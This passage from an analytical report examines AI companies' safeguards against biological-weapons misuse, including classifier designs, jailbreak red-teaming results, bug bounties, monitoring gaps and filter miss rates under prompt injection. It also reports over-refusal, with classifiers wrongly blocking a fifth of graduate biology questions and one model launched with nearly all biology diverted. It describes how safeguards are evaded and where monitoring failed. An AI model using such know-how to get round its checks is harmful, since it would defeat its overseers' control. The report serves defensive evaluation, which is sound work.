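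The difference in size is a concern because larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues trained five sizes on the same data. But Anthropic had improved its training method since the prototype. A version trained with the new method, using rules that covered the prototype's full range of subjects, let fewer of the red teamers' old prompts succeed and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

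Later figures from Anthropic suggest that the prototype's clean record did not carry over to the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 on CBRN questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports red teaming of this system, which it calls the last-generation system. It had an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier, with thresholds set for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Over 695,000 queries, red teamers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of these drew answers to all eight. They took 27 hours to find on average.

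This system is much closer than the prototype to the one Anthropic placed around Opus 4, though it may not be identical. Before the launch, Anthropic tested its ASL-3 classifiers on the same model, Sonnet 3.7, through another bug bounty. It disclosed at the time that this and other red teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and said it had found remedies for all of them.

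The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the first study's headline. A skilled person could find a universal jailbreak for a usable version of the classifiers, but it took tens of hours. That is still much harder than jailbreaking most other models at the time, for which Anthropic said anyone could find a working jailbreak with an internet search.

### Wrongful blocks and computing cost

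Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate or a figure for compute overhead for Opus 4. It expected false positives to affect "a narrow range of traffic" and called the overhead moderate. Readers have to rely on figures from the research systems, and the most quoted of these need careful interpretation.

The later version in the table above, which has rules only for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues measured this on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The figure for the broader CBRN rules, 1.74%, is more than four times as high, which shows how quickly wrongful blocks can increase when the rules cover more subjects.

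An average over all traffic also obscures how unevenly wrongful blocks are distributed. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens, so almost all wrongful blocks fall on the few who do. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on questions about chemistry. In a retraining experiment, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of the biology questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 21.5% after training on a batch of new attacks. A biologist would find it very hard to work with a system that blocked one in five such questions, even if it blocked almost nothing else.

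Adding 23.7% more compute would be expensive for a product used by millions. The extra compute is needed because two more language models have to read everything that Claude reads or writes. In 2025, Anthropic looked for ways to reuse work the main model had already done. Its best method added only about as much computation as one layer, which is one of the many stages through which a model passes text. This method detected harmful content slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25%. The researchers cautioned that they had used fixed test sets, and that attackers who adapt might do better.

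### A cheaper design that reads the model's activations

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that addressed the cost and a weakness in the design. In the older version, one classifier checked the prompt and the other checked only the reply. Attackers had found ways to make the prompt and the reply each look harmless on its own. These attacks also made Claude less capable. On the hardest part of GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers worried that someone would find an attack that weakened the model less.

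Anthropic's first change was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It made attacks harder but used 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic then added a first stage that uses little computation, screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. OpenAI's two tiers save computation in the same way, but its first tier screens for biological topics, while Anthropic's screens for signs of an attack.

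The last change replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. OpenAI added a similar check to its own models in July 2026. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*)

ψ stands for the activations at the current token, *W* for the weights, *b* for a constant and σ for a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Using Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the largest version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

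When training such a probe, the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens, because a single odd token can produce a high score. Each training example also has only one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful reply often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give high scores to ordinary opening sentences. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, which lets it treat a harmless beginning as harmless.

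On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes, so they did better together than either did alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

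| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at about 1% on Opus 4 traffic. The paper also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 research version to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third against the last-generation system in the table, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists may benefit less than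 the average user.

Robustness probably improved, but this is less certain because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards during the programme and found very few vulnerabilities. Even if the first and last systems had been equally weak, there would have been about a 15% chance that the last had at most one of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities.

Anthropic states that no red teamer has found a universal jailbreak for the final system after about 1,700 hours of attempts. To count as universal here, an attack had to get answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six, and the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. Expert red teamers outside the bounty programme also broke the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.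 Such experts would test the final system better than more hours from bounty hunters.

### Broader blocking on the 2026 Claude models

Anthropic accepted far more harmless queries being blocked with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than it had with Opus 4. The company's assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By the day after the release, The News International had published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026).

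A block on Fable 5 is milder than one on Opus 4, however. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system hands certain requests to a less capable model instead of rejecting them. A student whose harmless question is blocked still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This makes a low threshold for blocking easier to defend, if the weaker model is safe enough to handle the requests. Anthropic argues that Opus 5, which was the fallback model by August, cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can.

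On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update to these safeguards. In the preceding weeks, it had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the updated safeguards sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. If the launch version diverted nearly every biology question, the updated version would still divert around 15% of them. Anthropic expected the largest improvement for education and everyday health questions, such as interpreting laboratory results.

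Anthropic kept a safety margin that covers requests that are very probably harmless but close to the dual-use boundary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design all still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model keeps the same biological safeguards. Anthropic now judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, whereas before it said only that it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic offers the same model with more permissive safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

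## Detecting misuse, repairing gaps and controlling access

Every real-time safeguard has let something through in testing, so developers also look for harmful exchanges afterwards, remove the users responsible and try to repair each gap before others exploit it. They also lift the blocks for some vetted biologists, because legitimate research can need answers that the safeguards withhold.

### Reviewing conversations after the fact

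A real-time classifier has to use little enough compute to run on every exchange and be fast enough not to delay the reply. Offline monitoring examines conversations later, so it has neither constraint. For offline monitoring of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used slower, more powerful classifiers that perform better than the real-time ones but cannot stop a reply the user has already read. Anthropic's rules on privacy and data retention also limit which conversations it can examine.

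Anthropic wanted to use monitoring to learn how often harmful exchanges got past the real-time classifiers, which jailbreaks people were using, and how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests. It also planned to run the monitors on participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Because these participants attack the system openly, the share of them that the monitors caught would show how well the monitors worked.

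In May 2025 Anthropic called monitoring an important backstop. Nine months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company had "de-emphasized" monitoring because it was not actionable enough to be a priority. Anthropic gave no further explanation and no results from the planned test on bounty participants. Part of the reason may be that real attackers are rare, so even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. This layer deserves less weight for Anthropic's later models than the 2025 documents suggest.

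### Bans and referral to the police

OpenAI scans conversations with ChatGPT agent for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems flag accounts, and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, decide whether to ban them. Google DeepMind also follows automated flagging with human review. OpenAI takes measures against people who return through other accounts, but does not describe them. These measures matter because a banned attacker could otherwise simply open a new account. In extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police, but it does not define an extreme case.

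OpenAI tested this process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. Every tester active on those days entered the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned all of their accounts.

The test is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a cautious attacker. Red teamers spend their sessions trying to extract forbidden material and have no reason to hide it, since a ban does them no harm. Someone planning an attack could ask a few questions a week, mix them with ordinary coursework and spread them over several accounts. The test traffic also included no ordinary biologists, so it could not show how many innocent researchers the process would ban. OpenAI did not report how long each ban took, although it claims it can respond before misuse leads to severe harm. In a more informative test, red teamers would try to stay hidden among ordinary users for several weeks, and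 evaluators would count the useful answers each one collected before being banned.

Real cases became public in September 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases of dual-use biological research that could have aided weapons development. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response, and it says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

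These cases are better evidence than a staged test, but nobody knows how many others Anthropic missed. The users were researchers, whereas the developers' threat models centre on novices. Researchers may be more likely to try, or they may ask more openly and be easier to notice.

### Retraining a classifier on a reported attack

Banning one user does not stop others from using the same jailbreak. To close the gap, Anthropic uses a method called rapid response:

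1. Someone reports a jailbreak, or the company finds one in use.
2. A language model studies the example and writes many variations on it, each aimed at a different harmful request.
3. Engineers retrain the classifier on these variations, together with harmless conversations so that it does not simply learn to block more of everything.
4. They test the new classifier and put it into service.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested the idea on six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, generating about 1,000 variations per strategy. The best of their five methods was to fine-tune a classifier that screens the user's input. With a single example of each strategy, this method cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples without the variations,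 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used both.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming of its prototype classifiers. It split them by date, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier on those variations. The share of later prompts that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, or from roughly 880 prompts to about 42. The result is strong, but the red teamers had written the later prompts against the old classifier and could not adapt them to the new one. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks to evade it.

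The same retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Five more rounds with the same effect would take the rate above a third. Anthropic believed it could largely avoid such increases by adding more examples of advanced but harmless biology, but did not report trying this.

Retraining a classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected to finish many repairs within one to ten days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the repair could take weeks or months because it might require a new kind of defence.

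In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found through its bug bounty and outside red teaming, but that the repairs had taken longer than it wanted. It did not say how much longer. Training a classifier takes under an hour, so the delay probably came from other steps, such as designing or checking the fix. Before significantly changing its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bug bounty on the new version.

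OpenAI has a similar process for ChatGPT agent. It looks for jailbreaks on social media, in its own traffic and through a bounty. A dedicated team then checks that each jailbreak can be reproduced and that the safeguards missed it. The team patches the automated systems and decides whether the policy or the model's training also needs to change. OpenAI has used the same approach on attacks found by government testers. It did not publish repair times or an equivalent of Anthropic's retraining test.

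Rapid response fits the developers' assumption that an attacker needs help for weeks. Peng and colleagues noted that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A company can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about. In May 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for those that worked on more questions and drew out better answers. It reasoned that a skilled red teamer might need 50 hours to find a very good one, which would make the top reward worth $520 an hour.

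That rate applies only to people who succeed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that participants in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours in total, and that four teams won $55,000 between them. This averages about $15 an hour across all participants. The comparison is rough because the ongoing bounty has different rewards and also pays for partial successes, but someone deciding whether to take part can expect far less than $520 an hour.

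A finder might also sell a jailbreak or publish it to build a reputation. Anthropic undertook to watch for black-market prices above its own rewards and to consider paying more if it found them. Top rewards at both companies have since risen:

| Programme | Top reward | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $26,000 | Universal jailbreak for CBRN questions |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions |
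| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 | The same, without triggering moderation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $45,000 | Universal jailbreak, judged on eight biological questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets answers to five biological questions without triggering moderation |
| OpenAI, ongoing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge |

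OpenAI's bounties favored the first person or team to find a jailbreak, while Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, for ChatGPT agent, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to succeed with several prompts. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* kept this design. Once someone had claimed the prize, a person who found a different jailbreak had much less reason to report it. Anthropic's approach is better suited to finding all universal jailbreaks.

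OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced these separate contests with a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. Anthropic's maximum reward is less clear, because the public terms of its scheme, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, give it as $35,000 instead of $45,000.

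Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month between May 2025 and February 2026. Participants use a free version of the model on which the company can watch their attempts, including failed ones, and use them to train its classifiers.

Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms bar participants from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. This secrecy keeps working attacks away from people who would misuse them, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the jailbreaks or checking how quickly the companies fix them.

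### Did the one-day-in-five-to-ten forecast hold?

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how often such jailbreaks become public and how long each one lasts. If one appeared every month and was fixed in three days, a jailbreak would be available on one day in ten. If each repair took ten days, jailbreaks could become public no more than once every 50 to 100 days for the forecast to hold. One that took two months to fix would use up a year's allowance at one day in ten, and most of a year's allowance at one day in five.

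Besides the speed of repair, the forecast depended on Anthropic's expectations that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would notice them quickly, and that fixing one would help against others. Anthropic also expected few people to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers block a narrow range of subjects and legitimate users can apply for an exemption.

By February 2026, Anthropic had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch in May 2025. The forecast allowed for 27 to 55 days with one over those nine months, so as far as the company could tell, the result was well within the forecast.

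Anthropic's ability to find jailbreaks is less certain. It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if someone can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". It also pays outside firms to search hidden forums and black markets, and they found none there either, but Anthropic conceded that they might simply have failed to get into the right places. Offline monitoring could have provided a separate check by revealing jailbreaks in actual use, but Anthropic had given it a low priority.

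The forecast also leaves out jailbreaks that only a few people know. An attacker could independently discover a jailbreak that a bounty participant has reported while Anthropic is slowly repairing it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to help an attacker for long. It says that extensive red teaming finds only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one repair may close several.

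### Eleven months with the classifiers off

In a footnote to its forecast, Anthropic addressed periods when the output classifiers fail and Claude therefore answers harmful questions. It would treat such a period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expected these failures to be rare.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed a failure of this kind lasting from May 2025 to April 2026. During that period, the biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with the company's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so the traffic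 never reached any review system.

Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out the kind of attacker the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. That is probably right, though it depends on how much the model missed. The exercise also suggests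 that offline review can be more practical than Anthropic had thought from experience, since it reduced 133 million exchanges to a few dozen that people needed to read.

The forecast concerned jailbreaks that anyone could find, so this failure does not refute it. But the failure gave tens of thousands of people unguarded access for far longer than any public jailbreak is known to have lasted, and Anthropic's February assessment had not considered these platforms at all. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In February, Anthropic had promised to revisit repair times in its next report. The Next Web's account of that report mentions neither repair times nor the forecast.

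### Lifting the blocks for vetted biologists

Anthropic and OpenAI both place fewer restrictions on users they have vetted, but they differ in whom they accept and which blocks they lift.

In 2025, an organisation could qualify for a classifier exemption from Anthropic if it already had a relationship with the company and passed a manual check of its legitimacy, its basic security and its record of following the usage policy. In one document, Anthropic described this as a targeted exemption from certain classifier actions, and in another as access to models whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

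When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was still building its access programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. It planned to consider each customer's biosafety, security and intended use. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block help with weaponization. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could get a detailed protocol but not advice on evading DNA suppliers' checks. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, vetted laboratories could apply for some of the dual-use help that its monitor blocks for everyone else.

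Anthropic's exemptions had grown considerably by February 2026. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to provide Claude Gov, its product for classified American government networks, without classifiers to as many authorised users as it could serve. Millions of people hold the necessary security clearances, though they can use the product only from approved locations on isolated networks.

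Each exemption adds a way around the classifiers. An attacker could obtain one under false pretences, or steal the API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) of someone who has one. If each exempt account had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 3% with 300 accounts and 63% with 10,000. These odds are invented, and most thieves would have no interest in biology, but they show why vetting that is adequate for a small programme may not be for a large one.

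Anthropic tightened its rules as the number of exemptions grew. Since November 2025, it has exempted only individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, rather than the whole organisation. It also began to assess whether an applicant's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. In 2025, it judged misuse of an exemption "overall unlikely". In 2026, it called this "unlikely, though not implausible" and expected to grant more exemptions over time.

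An incident in spring 2026 showed how a stolen key can bypass the classifiers. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the problem only through an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes.

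## Google DeepMind and xAI: safeguards described without figures for each layer

Anthropic and OpenAI published enough figures about their safeguards for readers to debate them. In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI named many of the same layers but rarely reported how well each one worked. When reading their model cards, it helps to check whether a safeguard was aimed at weapons or at harmful content in general, and whether any figure measures that safeguard alone.

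### What Google DeepMind listed for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's August 2025 model card has two lists of safeguards. One covers the model's general safety, and the other covers safeguards the company added because it could not rule out that the model had reached its CBRN threshold.

| Safeguard | Aimed at CBRN? | What the card adds | Figure a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset filtering and conditional pretraining | No | Filtering for safety and quality | Share of text removed, effect on biological knowledge |
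| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | Feedback from people and from other models | Share of weapons requests refused |
| Product-level safety filtering | No | Nothing | Recall and false positives |
| Model-level and system-level interventions | Yes | Rapid updates when new kinds of misuse appear | Recall and false positives |
| Rate limits | Yes | Nothing | The limit itself |
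| Two-tier offline review | Yes | Automated flagging, then human reviewers, including CBRN experts | Recall, delay before review |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Possible action in egregious cases, after human review | Number of accounts, time to act |
| Red teaming of the safeguards | Yes | Continual tests, including universal jailbreaks | Hours spent, jailbreaks found |

"Model-level" probably refers to training and "system-level" to filters around the model, but the card does not explain either term. A reader cannot tell whether the system checks the user's prompt, the model's reply or both.

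The missing numbers matter a good deal. If finding a working jailbreak takes 300 attempts, a limit of 10 messages a day would stretch the work over a month, while a limit of 1,000 a day would barely slow it. Offline review cannot block a reply, so the amount an attacker can collect depends on how quickly reviewers act. Google DeepMind also uses this review to check how well its other safeguards work, so it probably has some estimate of what they miss.

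The card's figures on safe behaviour come from automated tests of Google's general content policies, on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and medical advice. Deep Think did 16.3% better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on text safety and 9.9% worse at following instructions while staying safe. Google links the worse result to needless refusals. Neither figure measures how often the safeguards stop a request for help with a weapon. The 15 experts who worked through attack scenarios did not measure this either, because they tested what the model could do with the new safeguards off.

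Google DeepMind put its evidence on the safeguards in a safety case, which it kept inside the company. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the September version of its policy, such a case may draw on refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks, how widely the company will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It may also take into account that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, since one more release would then add less risk. An approved safety case therefore does not necessarily mean that the safeguards are strong in themselves.

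### How the threshold changed

In August, the threshold concerned how much a model increased a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The September framework replaced this definition, and a model now reaches the threshold if, in reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is as well as on what the model can do. To use invented numbers, suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The model adds 400 expected deaths a year if two such attackers try every year, but only 20 if one tries every ten years. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it might reach the new threshold only in the first.

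In November, Google DeepMind applied the new definition in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not meet the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not reached even the alert threshold, which Deep Think had reached in August. Google DeepMind still kept CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Was the new threshold better calibrated?

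Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge and still add little danger if attackers lack equipment or materials, or if its answers are no better than what they could find online. The new definition is broader in one respect, because it also covers somewhat better-resourced attackers.

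The November report gives test results for Gemini 3 Pro as well as a new definition. Expert red teamers compared the model's help at each stage of an attack with what the web already offered, and found minimal uplift, mostly in time saved. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the model showed no statistically significant change from earlier Gemini models. Outside testers, whom the company did not name, found that the model might save time for technically trained users but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them.

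Google DeepMind also considered results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with language models or with the internet alone. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated it and helped pay for it. Such a trial is closer to the real concern than a written test. But the results were preliminary, the report gives no numbers from them, and the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro, not Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro.

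The main reason for doubt is that the definition and the evidence changed at the same time. In August, experts estimated that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Three months later, experts found minimal uplift from a newer model that did significantly better on a set of practical biology questions. Different scenarios or stricter scoring could explain the lower finding, but the report does not discuss it. The August experts had estimated how much time an attacker would save, but in November the company judged that saving time was not enough to add severe harm.

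The new definition also relies more on judgement. Google DeepMind calls its estimates of expected harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. The company describes its reassessment of Deep Think in a single sentence, without making clear whether it used the old definition or the new one.

The November evidence makes it plausible that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold under either definition. The case that Deep Think was also below it is much weaker, because outsiders have only the company's conclusion. Google DeepMind could largely settle the question by publishing both models' results under both definitions.

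Under the September framework, Google DeepMind counts a model that reaches no critical threshold as an acceptable risk and does not have to write a safety case for the model's safeguards. The CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro were therefore a voluntary precaution.

### Less detail about Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards

The report on Gemini 3 Pro is longer than the Deep Think card but describes the safeguards in less detail. It states that guardrails "may include" query filters, fine-tuning and input processing, so it is unclear whether the company used all of them. It does not mention rate limits, offline review or account enforcement.

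Google DeepMind does give a clearer rule for what the model may say. An answer breaks the rule if it helps concretely with an attack, and is acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. This resembles OpenAI's distinction between actionable detail and general explanation. But the company gives no figure for how often the model follows the rule. On its *Frontier safety* page, it promises "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in the safety reports. The Gemini 3 Pro report contains a plan for the model's CBRN safeguards but no results for them.

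Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) followed in February. According to a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the CBRN safeguards remained active, and the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the acceptable use rules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised again in April, keeps the critical CBRN threshold and adds a lower one, called a tracked capability level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The lower threshold partly closes a gap in the September definition, under which a model that made smaller attacks more likely might not have reached any threshold. Models at either level need an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but only those at the critical level also need a safety case.

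The April version also lets the company adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Anyone comparing two Gemini models therefore needs to know which alert threshold applied to each. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the revision an improvement overall but notes that the policy still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

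### xAI's refusal policy and filters

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The card that followed in August describes three safeguards against misuse: safety training, a refusal policy in the system prompt and filters on what users send.

Under xAI's refusal policy, Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, with extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. Dual-use biology questions seldom show such intent, so xAI's filters mattered more for them. The filters covered all of xAI's products and looked for particular subjects. xAI used them for biological and chemical weapons but not for radiological and nuclear ones, because it reasoned that governments already restrict the relevant information and materials.

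xAI also publishes the system prompts of its consumer products. Outsiders can therefore read one of its safeguards word for word, which is unusual, though the text alone does not show how reliably the model obeys it.

To test refusals, xAI wrote requests that showed clear criminal intent, translated them into several languages to produce thousands in total, and had another model grade the answers. The card reports that Grok 4's answer rate was 0.00, and at most 0.01 when testers added jailbreaks. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports almost identical results for a cheaper model on the same test.

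These figures show very little about biology. The Grok 4 Fast card lists twelve kinds of prohibited activity, and only one is CBRN weapons. A rate printed as 0.00 can be anything below 0.5%. If the test had equally many requests in each category, and all the failures concerned CBRN weapons, the model could have answered almost 6% of the CBRN requests and still scored 0.00. Neither card reports how the filters performed.

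The earlier results also covered only the English prompts, because of an error that xAI disclosed in its Grok 4.1 card in November. On the full multilingual test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. This does not show what Grok 4 would have scored, because Grok 4.1 is a different model, but the earlier near-zero rates should not be applied to other languages.

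### What changed in later Grok cards

The Grok 4.1 card was the first to report the filter's performance separately. On single prompts that sought restricted knowledge, the filter missed 3% in biology and almost none in chemistry. When testers added prompt injection, text meant to mislead the system, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. These are the most useful figures xAI published in 2025, because they show that the filter stopped most direct requests but became much weaker under attack. They come without a sample size or the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked.

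| Card | Harmful requests | Requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% answered, all subjects, English only | 0% to 1% answered |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% answered, all subjects, English only | 0% to 1% answered |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5% to 7% answered, all subjects | 0% to 2% answered |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% answered, all subjects | 0% to 2% answered |
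| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 97.9% refused in biology, 96.7% in chemistry | 0.73% answered |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 100% refused in biology and chemistry | 0.04% to 3.9% answered, depending on the test |

Grok 4.1 seems to have done better with jailbreaks than without them, probably because xAI had begun to count only the requests that the model would otherwise have refused.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) no longer gives the filter's miss rates. It repeats the earlier claim that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry, without the figures for prompt injection that had qualified it. The safety training had become more like OpenAI's, with examples that reason about the refusal policy and, in some domains, techniques similar to safe completion.

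The figures in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) are more relevant because they include separate results for dangerous biology requests. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the next model refused all such requests in the test. The test also included harmless requests, but the card does not give the number of requests or the share of harmless ones refused. It also does not separate the effect of training from that of the filters, which by then ran only "on some deployment surfaces". The card does not identify those surfaces, and a customer using Grok 4.6 through another one may have had one fewer layer of safeguards.

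Grok 4.6 scored much lower on a harder test within a few weeks of its perfect score on xAI's own requests. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports a test by the outside evaluator LatchBio, which gave AI agents 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in the test to exceed 50% on both.

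### What silence about a layer can mean

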